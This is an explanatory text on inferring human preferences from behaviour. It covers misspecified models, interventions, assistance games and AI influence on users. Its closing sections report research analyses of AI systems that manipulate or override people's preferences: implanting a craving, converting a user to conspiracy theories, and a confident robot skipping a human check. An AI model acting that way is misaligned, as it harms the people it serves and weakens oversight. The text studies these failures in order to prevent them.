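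| Inferred rewards for cake, fruit and no lunch | What they imply | Straight-line distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 0, −100 | The same ranking | 140 | 0 |
| 0, 1, −1 | Her top two choices swapped | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0, 0 | She doesn't care | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| −0.01, 0, 0.01 | The opposite ranking | 1.4 | 1 |

The last column uses the STARC distance, a measure from *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023). To compute it, the observer first replaces each reward function with the shortest one that differs from it only by potential shaping or by shifts of reward between an action's possible outcomes that leave the action's average reward unchanged. These changes don't affect how a reward function ranks policies. A reward function's length is the square root of the sum of its squared rewards. The observer then divides each of the resulting functions by its length, so that scale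 no longer matters. The STARC distance is half the straight-line distance between the results.

The distance is 0 exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. A distance of 0.5 is a large error, whether the typical distance between unrelated reward functions is 0.5, as Skalse and Abate say, or 0.71, which their formula gives for two at right angles.

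The measure is useful because it limits regret. Suppose an assistant switches from one policy to another that the inferred reward function ranks at least as high. Skalse and colleagues prove that the person's loss is at most

U × (STARC distance) × (value of the best policy − value of the worst),

where U is a constant that depends on the environment. They also prove a matching lower bound, so a large distance means that some such switch would be costly. In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for each of two earlier measures.

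### Errors that do no harm

Using the STARC distance between reward functions, Skalse and Abate describe every error that is harmless for an observer who assumes a noisy chooser. An error is harmless exactly when the person's real planner produces the policy that the assumed planner would have produced for a slightly different reward function. For example, the error is harmless if Ana behaves exactly as the model predicts for someone who wants nearly what she wants.

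This condition is hard to check directly, but their 2023 paper gives simpler answers for the three usual models. In these papers, a Boltzmann-rational person applies the logit rule to values calculated as if all their later choices will be perfect. Under maximum causal entropy, the person allows for noise in their later choices.

| What the observer assumes | Errors that leave the best policies correct | Errors that leave the whole ranking correct |
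|---|---|---|
| Perfect choices | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any planner that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong noise level |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong noise level |

The middle row implies that the inference survives mild situational influences. If Ana wants cake, and moving it to the back lowers the rate at which she takes it from 80% to 55%, she still takes the better option more often than not. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will correctly conclude from her choices in either place that she wants cake. If the rate falls to 30%, she takes the worse option most of the time, and the guarantee no longer applies.

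A wrong noise level is harmless when choosing Ana's lunch because it only rescales her inferred rewards. It would still distort a comparison between her rewards and a colleague's, and the STARC distance won't detect this error because it doesn't depend on scale.

### A wrong discount factor

Errors about how much a person cares about the future are more dangerous. Let σ be 1, and suppose Ana gets a reward of 0.5 from taking a slice of sugary cake. Each slice also gives her toothache ten days later, with a reward of −4. Her discount factor is 0.95 per day, so at lunch the toothache counts for −4 × 0.95¹⁰ = −2.39. Taking the cake is therefore worth 0.5 − 2.39 = −1.89 compared with leaving it, and she takes it on 13% of visits.

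The observer knows how bad a toothache is for Ana but assumes a discount factor of 0.90, so the toothache should count for only 4 × 0.90¹⁰ = 1.39 in her choice. The observer attributes the remaining −0.50 to the cake itself and concludes that Ana dislikes it as much as she actually likes it. If the canteen introduces a sugar-free version, she will take it on 62% of visits, but the observer predicts 38% and tells the assistant to leave it.

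Knowing how bad toothache is protected the observer from the ambiguity that shaping causes. Without such knowledge, much smaller errors can do the same damage. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a traveller who can go straight to a destination or stop at one place on the way. If the reward for the first leg of the indirect route rises by 0.90x and the reward for the second leg falls by x, the two changes cancel for a traveller with a discount factor of 0.90. For a traveller with a discount factor of 0.91, the value of the indirect route falls by 0.01x. Since x can be as large as we like, this loss can outweigh every other reward in the example.

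They prove that the same thing happens in any environment where actions affect what comes next. However close the assumed discount factor is to the real one, no guarantee better than a STARC distance of 0.5 is possible. The result applies to all three usual models, and to any other model in which shaping leaves behaviour unchanged.

Many reward functions produce the same behaviour in a person with a given discount factor. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that the distance between two of these reward functions can reach 1 when we judge them using another discount factor. An observer who settles on a single answer must then be at least half that distance from one of the two, which gives the figure of one half. In 2023, Skalse and Abate had still presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly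 correct ranking of policies.

### A wrong model of the environment

The same limit of 0.5 applies when the observer is wrong about what actions lead to. Suppose the canteen sells wrapped cakes, half of them lemon and half chocolate. Ana's reward is −1 for lemon and 3 for chocolate, so a wrapped cake is worth 1 to her on average. She takes one on 73% of visits.

An observer who believes that 90% of the cakes are lemon could explain this with a reward of 1.5 for lemon and −3.5 for chocolate, since 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 3.5 = 1. An assistant with the same false belief would still bring her a wrapped cake, because its error about the proportions cancels its error about the rewards. If it later learned the real proportions but kept the same rewards, it would calculate an average reward of −1 and stop bringing her the cakes, which would serve her worse.

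A more accurate observer, who believes that 51% are lemon, could make the same mistake, but only by giving lemon a reward of 99 and chocolate −101. If the observer is sure that every filling has a reward between −5 and 5, the average reward under the real proportions must be between 0.9 and 1.1. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the possible reward functions may remove some of their negative results. In their extreme example, only one event carries any reward, so a wrong discount factor doesn't change which policy is best. But the limits may exclude what the person really wants.

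### Small errors in the observed policy

Observers usually estimate a policy from a sample, so the estimate is likely to contain small errors. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous behavioural model guarantees that such errors are harmless. A model is continuous if a small change in reward makes only a small change in behaviour. If Ana takes cake on 50.5% of visits, the logit rule gives a reward of +0.02σ, and if she takes it on 49.5%, the rule gives −0.02σ. The policies are almost identical, but the STARC distance between the rewards is 1.

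This result may also apply to people with strong preferences, because the observer doesn't know σ, and for a very erratic chooser 0.02σ could be a strong preference. Ignoring reward functions with small numbers doesn't avoid the problem, because a reward function can contain large numbers that consist almost entirely of shaping, so that a tiny remainder decides how it ranks policies. But the result concerns near-ties, so an observer who measures Ana's rate at the till as 79% instead of 80% will still draw the same conclusion about cake.

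### A more hopeful result

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they also begin with a negative result. When actions can vary continuously, a person can be almost identical to the model but have a bias affecting exactly the actions that the observer happened to record, and the error in the inferred reward can then be very large. They consider such a person too contrived to worry about.

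Their main theorem describes the reward function by a list of parameters θ, such as the reward for cake. With θ\* the true values and θ̃ the inferred ones, they prove that

expected squared distance between θ̃ and θ\* ≤ (2/c) × D.

D is the average *Kullback-Leibler divergence* between the person's choices and the choices the model predicts for someone with the true reward. It is 0 when the two match and grows as the real choices become less likely under the model. The number c measures how sharply the fit worsens as θ moves away from its best value.

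The theorem assumes that only one value of θ fits the data best. It also assumes that the choice probabilities are *strongly log-concave* in θ, which ensures that c is above zero. Hong and colleagues explain that log-concavity roughly means that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action attractive again. They give a counterexample on a three-by-three grid, where moving up is best when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

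We can apply the theorem to Ana's toothache, counting only her choice at lunch. Suppose the observer considers rewards for the sugary cake between −1 and 1. Then c is about 0.03, and if the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.90, D is about 0.07. The theorem limits the squared error to 4.6, which rules out nothing because the largest possible squared error in that range is 4. The actual squared error is 1, enough to reverse the sign of the inferred reward. If the observer instead assumes a discount factor of 0.945, the limit falls to about 0.06, and the observer can be sure, given plenty of data, that Ana likes the cake. Improving the model does help here, as Hong and colleagues hoped, but the model has to be very good before the theorem gives a useful limit.

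In their experiments, too, small differences between person and model led to small errors in the inferred reward. In simulated grids, they varied how far a person underestimated the risk of slipping or undervalued later rewards. In the video game Lunar Lander, they used simulated players with false beliefs about physics or too little practice. They also recorded ten people playing the game, trained a program to imitate them, and moved the observer's model step by step towards that imitation. The error in the inferred reward fell as the model improved.

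However, each experiment had only one unknown number, such as the reward for reaching the goal or the position of the landing pad, so it could not include the shaped reward functions on which Skalse and Abate's negative results depend. Skalse and Abate also object that several reward functions fit equally well in most real cases, that straight-line distance is a poor measure of error, and that nobody has shown when strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues had acknowledged much of this. They warned that relying on their bound when its conditions fail could lead to catastrophically bad inferences that go unnoticed.

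The two sets of results are compatible because an observer can tolerate a slightly wrong model when they know nearly everything about the form of the reward, but has no such protection when they let the reward vary freely. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) supports the more hopeful results under similar restrictions. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the observer sees the person act in several environments. Misspecification, such as a wrong noise level, then adds an error proportional to how far the person falls short of the best policy. To calculate that shortfall for someone like Ana, the observer would already have to know what she wants.

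### Options that the person didn't have

Even so, a crude model of the chooser can still lead to wrong inferences, as simulations by Chan and colleagues showed. In one, a short-sighted agent goes to a reward at the bottom of a grid because it doesn't look far enough ahead to consider the one at the top. An observer who assumes the agent weighed both will conclude that the top reward can't be much larger.

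Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied mistakes about which options a person was choosing between. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered a cheaper, larger packet will infer that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

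They tested such mistakes with simulated people who crossed grids containing lava, where the robot assumed a different set of possible routes from the one each person had. Regret here is how much less reward the robot earns than it would if it knew the person's real options, so it is negative when a mistake happens to help.

| The robot's list of options compared with the person's | Where the best option is | Average regret |
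|---|---|---|
| Shorter | On both lists | 0.04 |
| Longer | On both lists | −0.04 |
| Partly different | On both lists | 0.00 |
| Longer | Only on the robot's list | 0.23 |
| Partly different | Only on the robot's list | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes didn't change what the robot did. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst at 24.7. These can happen when the person picks the best of a bad set and that pick is the worst option on the robot's list, which leads the robot to infer the opposite of the truth.

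Ana's 30% could result from a mistake of this kind. Suppose that, as in the voucher example, she notices what is at the back on only 37.5% of visits. An observer who assumes that she always sees it infers a reward of −0.85σ. One who counts only the visits when she saw it infers +1.39σ, the same as at the till. On the other visits she didn't know cake was an option, so leaving it is no evidence about whether she wants it.

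Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming a long list of options, because this makes the worst kind of mistake less likely. That advice wouldn't help Ana, because the observer is misled by including cake that she hasn't seen. They chose most of the lists at random, so the averages don't show how often each mistake happens in real life. When they simulated a more realistic bias, in which people considered only routes ending at the goal, the regret was 0.67. One kind of mistake is easy to catch. If a person picks something that isn't on the robot's list, the list is wrong, and the robot should fall back on a safe policy.

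### Checking an inferred reward function

One can test how much a fitted reward function depends on the behavioural model by refitting it under other plausible models. For the sugary cake, each discount factor listed below fits Ana's 13% perfectly.

| Assumed discount factor | Inferred reward for cake | Predicted rate for sugar-free cake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | −1.11 | 25% |
| 0.90 | −0.50 | 38% |
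| 0.95 | +0.50 | 62% |
| 0.99 | +1.72 | 85% |

The sign of Ana's inferred reward for cake changes at about 0.93, so an observer who can't rule out values on either side shouldn't claim to know whether she likes the cake. But refitting can't expose an error that all the models share. In every row, Ana knows that the cake causes her toothache. If she doesn't know this, her reward for cake is −1.89, which is outside the table's range.

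The observer can also compare which choices score highest under the fitted reward functions. While only the sugary cake is on sale, leaving it scores highest under all four. The best choice differs between them when the sugar-free cake is available, so the comparison has to cover the situations in which the assistant will act. For larger problems, finding the STARC distance between two fitted reward functions takes less computation than finding a full policy for each. But sample-based estimates of this distance can be noisy. In a simulated robot task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 2, between two equivalent reward functions. Agreement is also weak evidence if the models of the chooser are similar, because they may all lead to the same wrong choice.

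A third check is to leave a whole situation out of the fit, such as every visit when the cake was at the back, and then predict the choices made in it. Leaving out random visits is too easy a test, since the remaining visits cover the same situations. A model fitted only at the till, with no effect of position, would also predict 80% at the back and be badly wrong. The observer could similarly use sales of the sugar-free cake to find that 0.90 was the wrong discount factor.

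No test of this kind can distinguish between planner-reward pairs that predict the same choices. Skalse and colleagues add that a good score holds only for situations like those in the test, and that acting on a reward function leads to new situations. An assistant that puts cake on Ana's tray every day soon has to judge whether she wants a tenth slice in a row, and her old record contains no such choice.

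## Asking questions and changing the situation instead of only watching

An observer can create an informative situation instead of waiting for one. Ana's record so far fits two explanations, and the canteen could test them by hanging a sign at the door on days when there is cake at the back of the room. If she wants cake but overlooks it there, the sign should raise her rate of taking it from 30% towards 80%. If she would rather go without and gives in only when cake is within reach, the sign should change little.

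Some changes are less useful because rival explanations predict the same response to them. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of more and less useful changes for a person who learns from experience.

### A misperception that watching cannot detect

In their model, a user repeatedly chooses among options that each succeed with a fixed probability. The user has a rough idea of each probability and revises it by Bayes' rule after every outcome. To choose, the user randomly draws a success rate for each option from these beliefs and takes the option with the highest draw, a method called *Thompson sampling*. The user reasons correctly but may misperceive outcomes. The observer, an AI system, sees the choices but not the outcomes.

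The simplest misperception is a fixed one. A success registers as a success with probability u, and a failure passes as a success with probability v. An option that really succeeds at rate μ then seems to the user to succeed at rate

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ).

Suppose Ana chooses each day between cake, which is good 70% of the time, and fruit, which is good 40% of the time. If u is 0.9 and v is 0.2, the rates she experiences are

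- 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.69 for cake;
- 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.48 for fruit.

Now suppose another customer perceives everything correctly, in a canteen where cake is good 69% of the time and fruit 48%. If this customer and Ana start with the same beliefs, they are equally likely to make each choice and have each experience on the first day. After the same experiences, they again hold the same beliefs, so the same is true on every later day. Biechy and colleagues conclude that the two are equally likely to make any given series of choices, however long the observer watches. Any rule for telling them apart by their choices is therefore wrong about at least one of them at least half the time.

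In this example the misperception does little harm, because cake still seems better than fruit and Ana will probably settle on it. But if u were 0.3 and v were 0.8, cake would seem good 45% of the time and fruit 60%. She would come to favour fruit, and an observer who trusted her choices would conclude that fruit served her better.

Simulation results match the theorem. Statistical classifiers that saw up to 800 choices per user and Qwen3-4B, a small language model, were both right 50% of the time. An observer who also saw the real outcomes could learn which users were biased. A canteen that tracks how good its cake is would therefore have less need to experiment on Ana.

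### Making an option fail

The positive result concerns a different error, *confirmation bias*. In this version of the model, users always notice an option's successes, but the more confident they are in the option, the less likely they are to notice its failures. In one set of 4,000 simulations, 1,824 biased users started with a high opinion of an option that succeeded half the time and became locked into it, although another option succeeded 80% of the time. After 1,000 choices, biased users had lost 17 times as much reward as unbiased ones.

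To expose the bias, the observer makes the user's favourite option fail repeatedly. In the main simulation, the user begins as if they had seen the option succeed five times and fail once, so they expect a success rate of 5/6, or 83%. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user expects 5/22, or 23%, and usually switches to another option. A biased user who mistook all 16 failures for successes expects 21/22, or 95%, and keeps choosing the same one.

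Biechy and colleagues tried two versions of the test. In one, the observer also makes the user pick the option every time. In the other, the user chooses freely, and the option fails whenever they pick it. The table gives the number of rounds needed to classify 95% of users correctly. Its first column follows from the paper's formula for the bias.

| How often a biased user at first takes a failure for a success | Rounds with forced choices | Rounds with free choices |
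|---|---|---|
| Over 99.9% | 16 | 27 |
| 92% | 18 | 34 |
| 89% | 24 | Not reached in 600 |

The test works well only when the bias is extreme. Each failure the user recognizes lowers their confidence, which makes them more likely to recognize the next one, so a moderately biased user also gives up the option. When Biechy and colleagues had Qwen3-4B play the user, it reported a failure as a success at most 35% of the time, a much weaker bias than any in the table. They did not test people.

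Forced failures can also reveal nothing about a fixed misperception. If v is 0, the biased user never mistakes a failure for a success, so a forced failure looks the same to her as to an unbiased user. Forced successes might then separate the two, since the biased user would miss some. If v is above 0, as in Ana's case, forced failures do affect the two users differently, but Biechy and colleagues haven't calculated how many it would take to tell them apart. With v at 0.2, cake that always failed would still seem good to Ana 20% of the time. That is less than the 48% for fruit, so she would probably give up cake as an unbiased user would, but a little later.

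They also have not shown that intervention is necessary to detect confirmation bias, since watching alone might be enough. Their proof that intervention succeeds covers only this bias, and their proof that watching fails covers only fixed misperceptions.

### What the test costs the person

For Ana, the test would mean bad cake at 16 lunches in a row. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that this many failures would be far too disruptive in real use and could make people frustrated or distrustful. Unbiased users also had about 16 failures on average with forced choices, and about 10 with free ones. Free choice helps biased users less, because they keep picking the option that fails.

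Forcing failures can also make the evidence ambiguous. If Ana stops taking cake after a week of bad slices, she may have learned that the cake is bad, or she may have lost faith in the canteen. Biechy and colleagues say that nobody should fabricate outcomes, and that tests should be consensual and low-stakes and use counter-evidence that people can verify. For example, staff could show Ana an honest count of how often the cake had been bad and see whether her order changed. This is kinder, but the theorem about forced failures doesn't establish how well it would work.

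### Choosing the most informative situation

Many useful changes to the situation don't deceive anyone. Watching the person in a second environment can help identify the reward function, and Villin and colleagues ask which environments to choose when demonstrations are hard to obtain. Their program first observes the person in each available environment. It then repeatedly picks the environment where behaviour depends most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. For example, watching Ana for one day with a lighter cake would reveal more than watching her for another day with the heavy one that makes her sleepy.

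In a test with simulated experts in 100 mazes with three possible goals, a version that actively chose mazes from the start did as well after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did after 100. The version with the initial round, which is the one the guarantee covers, caught up after about 60. The program often chose mazes in which no goal was reachable. An expert in such a maze wanders evenly, which shows that the squares within reach are all worth the same. Choosing among environments brought no benefit when they all revealed the same information.

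These results assume that experts choose optimally, apart from random noise of a known size. An observer with a wrong model of Ana would choose the situations that look most informative under that model, and those situations might not reveal the error.

### Drawing attention to what a person neglected

An observer can also change what a person attends to. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider someone teaching a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee. In the demonstrations, the person keeps the mug upright but moves it past a laptop at widely varying distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy with the mug to think about it.

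Their model makes the probability of a demonstration τ proportional to

exp(Σ β_i θ_i φ_i(τ)),

where φ_i is a feature such as distance from the laptop, θ_i is how much the person cares about it, and β_i is how much attention they paid to it. If either θ_i or β_i is zero, the feature has no effect on the demonstration, so the observer can't tell indifference from inattention.

The robot looks for features that vary more than they would if the person had been paying attention to them. It names one, for instance by saying it is unsure how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations. In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, this raised the quality of the inferred reward by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Asking for more demonstrations without an explanation lowered it by about 2 points, and so did showing people what the robot had learned before asking.

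Most of this gain came from how the program used the demonstrations. After naming a feature, the program relied on the new demonstrations for that feature and on the old ones for everything else. Naming the feature mattered largely because it justified this weighting, which rests on an assumption about what people had attended to. When the researchers removed the weighting, the demonstrations given after an explanation also made the inferred reward worse. When they applied it in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer statistically significant.

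The study couldn't show whether the method recognises real indifference, because the researchers told participants to care about all the features. In the full method, a language model first removes features that a typical person would consider unimportant, so someone with an unusual concern might never be asked about it.

Later that year, in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the same researchers replaced the extra demonstrations with choices between two movements. The robot discards what it had inferred about the neglected features, keeps the rest, and asks about pairs that differ in what it still needs to learn. In simulations, this beat the standard way of choosing questions by 13% on average after five questions, and by 30.8% in the best case. In a study with 12 people, better starting assumptions and an explanation of what to focus on each improved the inferred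 reward, and the two together improved it most.

However, directing people's attention to one feature can lead them to neglect the others. In simulations where the person had neglected only one feature, the explanations helped at first, but the inferred reward got worse as the person gave more answers. People who judge only the distance to the laptop don't reveal how they would weigh it against keeping the mug upright. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. Asking Ana about sugar would have the same drawback, since she might give sugar more weight in her answer than she wants it to have at lunch.

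### Simply asking people what they want

The observer could ask Ana whether she wants cake. Her answer would be useful, but answers are behaviour too, and they can depend on how the observer asks, just as people ranked the bets differently when pricing them than when choosing between them.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked at whether rewording a request to an AI system, without changing its meaning, affected how harmful people rated it on a scale from 0 to 100. The same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Ghafouri and colleagues also cite earlier research in which the order of presentation changed people's judgements.

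These inconsistencies don't average out. The less consistent half of the raters judged requests to be about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did, and removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The inferred preference can therefore depend on whose answers the observer trusts. The remaining raters may not be right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing people would produce a better reward model.

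An observer can repeat a question, reword it and change the order of the options. If Ana's answer stays the same each time, wording and order are unlikely to explain it. But she could consistently take "Do you want cake?" to mean "Do you feel like cake now?" when the observer means "Would you like cake to be part of your lunch?" These checks would not reveal that misunderstanding.

Some researchers deliberately use the influence that questions have on answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) point out that an observer can change how people answer so that they fit the behavioural model better. They taught participants the scoring rules of a simple driving game and asked them to compare short routes. A person might prefer the route that collects more points along the way, or the one with better decisions, even if those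 only pay off later. A program that assumes the wrong basis for the person's preference can infer the wrong reward.

Training people in one standard made their answers fit it significantly better. Changing only the question also moved answers towards the intended standard, but the effect was significant only for some standards and settings. When participants learned a standard in one game and then judged a different game, training worked for adding up points but not for judging decisions, perhaps because the harder calculation tired them.

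This approach makes sense when the experimenters know the reward function, as they did here, because they can check whether the new answers lead to it. An observer can't check Ana's taste for cake that way, so if coaching changed her answers, the observer couldn't tell whether she was expressing her own preference more clearly or had adopted the coach's.

Forcing people to choose between options they can't compare also makes them look irrational, because they may choose differently each time (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*). Letting them answer "I can't say" avoids recording these choices as preferences. The driving study offered a "can't tell" option and left those responses out of the analysis.

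Answers about facts are often easier to interpret than answers about wants. If Ana says she didn't see the cake at the back, she has little reason to lie, and the observer could compare her answer with where she looked. Her answer would support the explanation that she overlooks the cake, and she wouldn't have to judge how much she likes it.

### Assistance games

Demonstrations, questions and corrections can all be moves in an *assistance game*. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define this as a game where a human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ, such as how much Ana likes cake. Ana knows θ, while the robot has only a probability for each possible value. Because they share the reward, the robot benefits from learning θ, and Ana benefits from helping it learn.

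After seeing Ana take action a in state s, the robot updates its belief:

new probability of θ ∝ old probability of θ × π_H(a | s, θ),

where ∝ means "proportional to" and π_H is the policy the robot expects of a human with preference θ. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) emphasises that the update depends on this entire policy, including what the human would have done with other preferences.

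Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that Ana wants cake or would rather go without, and then sees her leave cake at the back. If it assumes that she always sees the cake and chooses wrongly 20% of the time, the probability that she wants cake falls to 20%. If it assumes that she notices things at the back on only 37.5% of visits, the probability falls only to 43%. So even a robot that is uncertain about θ can misjudge what she wants if it assumes the wrong planner.

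The model also allows people to teach the robot. If Ana knows the robot is learning, she may fetch cake from the back once, even when she is tired, so that it brings her cake from then on. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that people also teach this way in the solutions to larger games, and that robots serve them better by interpreting their actions as lessons. Their method also works with humans who aren't fully rational, but the robot still needs a description of how those humans choose.

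Assistance games are attractive for safety because a robot that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them overrule it. Suppose bringing cake is worth 1 if Ana wants it and −1 if she doesn't, and doing nothing is worth 0. The robot can bring cake immediately or ask first and do as she says.

| Robot's probability that Ana wants cake | Bring it immediately | Ask, if her answers are always right | Ask, if 20% of her answers are wrong |
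|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

If Ana always answers correctly, asking is better in both rows. If she sometimes makes mistakes, a robot that is 90% sure calculates that it will do better by not asking. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot will always stay under the supervision of a rational human, but that to stay under the supervision of a less rational one, it must represent its uncertainty about what the human wants. Representing uncertainty may still not be enough if the robot became 90% sure by using a wrong model of Ana's mistakes.

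In the original assistance game, the human's preference θ also stays fixed. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets θ change from round to round, but the human still knows it each time. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that uncertainty about which reward function a person has differs from uncertainty about whether they have one at all. Assistance games represent only the first kind.

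### Why interventions don't escape the impossibility proof

In Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, the observer already knows how the person would act under every possible intervention, but still can't rule out any reward function.

Interventions are still valuable because real observers know only a very small part of anyone's policy. If the sign at the door raises Ana's rate of choosing cake at the back to 80%, the observer can reject the explanation that she gives in only to cake within reach. But she may prefer to go without cake and give in whenever something reminds her of it. The observer could test that explanation too, but another planner would fit the new result.

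The forced-failure test identifies a biased user because the observer assumes there are only two kinds of user, both of whom want successes and choose by Thompson sampling. Someone who keeps choosing a failing option out of habit, or because they value it for another reason, would also look biased. If Ana kept taking bad cake for 16 days, she might be missing the evidence, or she might like the baker. Biechy and colleagues accept that their guarantees hold only within the assumed set of models.

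An intervention therefore reveals most about preferences when the observer has good reason to interpret the response one way rather than another. The free vouchers were informative only because nearly everyone wants £5; otherwise, leaving one behind would be as ambiguous as leaving the cake.

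## When the AI system influences the person it is learning from

An AI system that serves Ana all year changes her situation constantly, whereas a canteen that tests her with a sign at the door changes it for only a few days. The AI system controls what she sees first and what takes effort to find, so it learns from choices that it helped to produce.

### A recommendation that confirms itself

Suppose a program decides where to put the cake. For the first month, it picks the place at random. After that, it puts the cake by the till if Ana seems to like it and at the back if she doesn't. The program records how often she takes cake but ignores where the cake was.

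| Visits with cake by the till, first month | Cake taken, first month | Where the program then puts the cake | Cake taken, second month | Inferred reward for cake (in σ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | By the till | 80% | +1.39 |
| 25% | 42.5% | At the back | 30% | −0.85 |

Ana is the same person in both rows, and the first month's rates differ only because the cake happened to be by the till more often in one than in the other. The program then moves the cake based on its guess, so the second month's record seems to confirm whatever it guessed.

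Nobody designed this program to manipulate Ana. Recording the cake's position with each choice would reveal the problem, but only if the position keeps changing. Once the program has settled on one place, the new data can't show how position affects her choices. To keep that effect measurable, the program could continue to move the cake at random on a few days a month, though this would sometimes put it where the program predicts she doesn't want it.

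### Overridden preferences

In an appendix to their impossibility proof, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from the resulting sales that they really like the product. Stronger methods could include propaganda, drugs or forced brain surgery. Armstrong and Mindermann call all of these *overriding* a person's reward function.

In their model, the system decides once, at the start, whether to leave the person alone or make them pursue a reward function that the system chooses. The person's policy specifies what they do in each case.

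Suppose that Ana always takes fruit if left alone and always takes cake after an advertising campaign. Three planner-reward pairs fit:

- She chooses rationally throughout, and wants fruit without the campaign and cake after it.
- The campaign took over her choices, but by coincidence it made her take the cake that she would want after it anyway.
- The campaign took over her choices, and she wants fruit throughout.

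The remaining combination, in which she chooses rationally and wants fruit throughout, wrongly predicts that she will take fruit after the campaign.

Armstrong and Mindermann use regret to define what is wrong in the third case. A system overrides a person's reward function when it puts them in a situation where their behaviour has high regret according to that function. If fruit is worth 1 to Ana and cake −1, the campaign causes her a regret of 2 at every lunch under the third pair and none under the first two. A truthful advertisement for a better fruit salad would not raise her regret, so the definition also distinguishes information from manipulation.

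But an observer must choose a reward function before applying the definition, and Ana's behaviour fits all three pairs. A system that adopts the first pair will calculate that its campaign did no harm.

### Why an unlikely reading can be worth acting on

Even a system that considers the convenient reading very unlikely may gain by manipulating her. Let ε be the probability it gives to Ana really wanting whatever the manipulation makes her pursue. If she already chooses rationally, leaving her alone earns the most that her original reward function allows. Overriding her earns, on average,

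ε × (the most she can get under the new reward function) + (1 − ε) × (what her new behaviour is worth under the original one).

The system chooses the new reward function, so it can look for one that is easy to satisfy and hardly interferes with what she wanted before. Suppose that Ana's usual lunch is worth 0.6 to her. The system could give her a craving to tap her spoon on the tray before eating. Under the new reward function, a lunch with tapping is worth 1. Under the original one, it is worth 0.599, because tapping is a slight nuisance. If ε is 1%, overriding her has an expected reward of

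0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.599 = 0.603,

which is more than 0.6. The system would give her the craving even though it is 99% sure that she has no wish to tap a spoon. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that a small chance of God's existence justifies belief because the reward would be so large.

Setting ε to zero would remove the incentive. But the system could then never infer that someone had acquired a new taste with its help, for example by following its suggestion to try a dish.

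They also admit a weakness in the definition. If Ana wants cake but overlooks it when it is at the back, her average regret in that situation is 0.7. Brain surgery that forced her to take cake every time would reduce it to 0. Because the definition has no neutral default, leaving her as she is counts as an override but the surgery does not. A system that maximised expected reward would choose the surgery even if it gave no weight to the convenient reading. Armstrong and Mindermann say that their formalism doesn't yet capture mental integrity or self-determination. An observer could add Ana's wish to decide for herself to her reward function, but would have to infer how much it matters to her, and the surgery would change the behaviour that might reveal this.

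### Reward functions that change

Advertising might also give Ana a new preference, in which case neither her old reward function nor her new one is obviously the right standard. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to cover such changes. Their *dynamic reward Markov decision process* adds a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of θ has its own reward function R_θ. The transition probabilities take the form

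T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

so an action a by the AI system can change both the world, from s to s′, and the standard by which the person judges it, from θ to θ′.

In their main example, a system decides each day whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes them at first, so the first day's exposure has a reward of −100. It also turns him into a believer, and he then values each further day at +100. If the system does nothing, he returns to his original state. Counting a day without exposure as 0, n days of exposure give a total of

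−100 + 100(n − 1).

Bob's total satisfaction is zero after two days and positive from the third day on. A recommender that plans at least three days ahead and adds up his satisfaction as he feels it each day will therefore convert him.

The original Bob would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he came to believe them, but Bob as a believer would want it always to show them, even if he stopped believing. Carroll and colleagues call a case like this, where no policy is best by both standards, *normatively ambiguous*.

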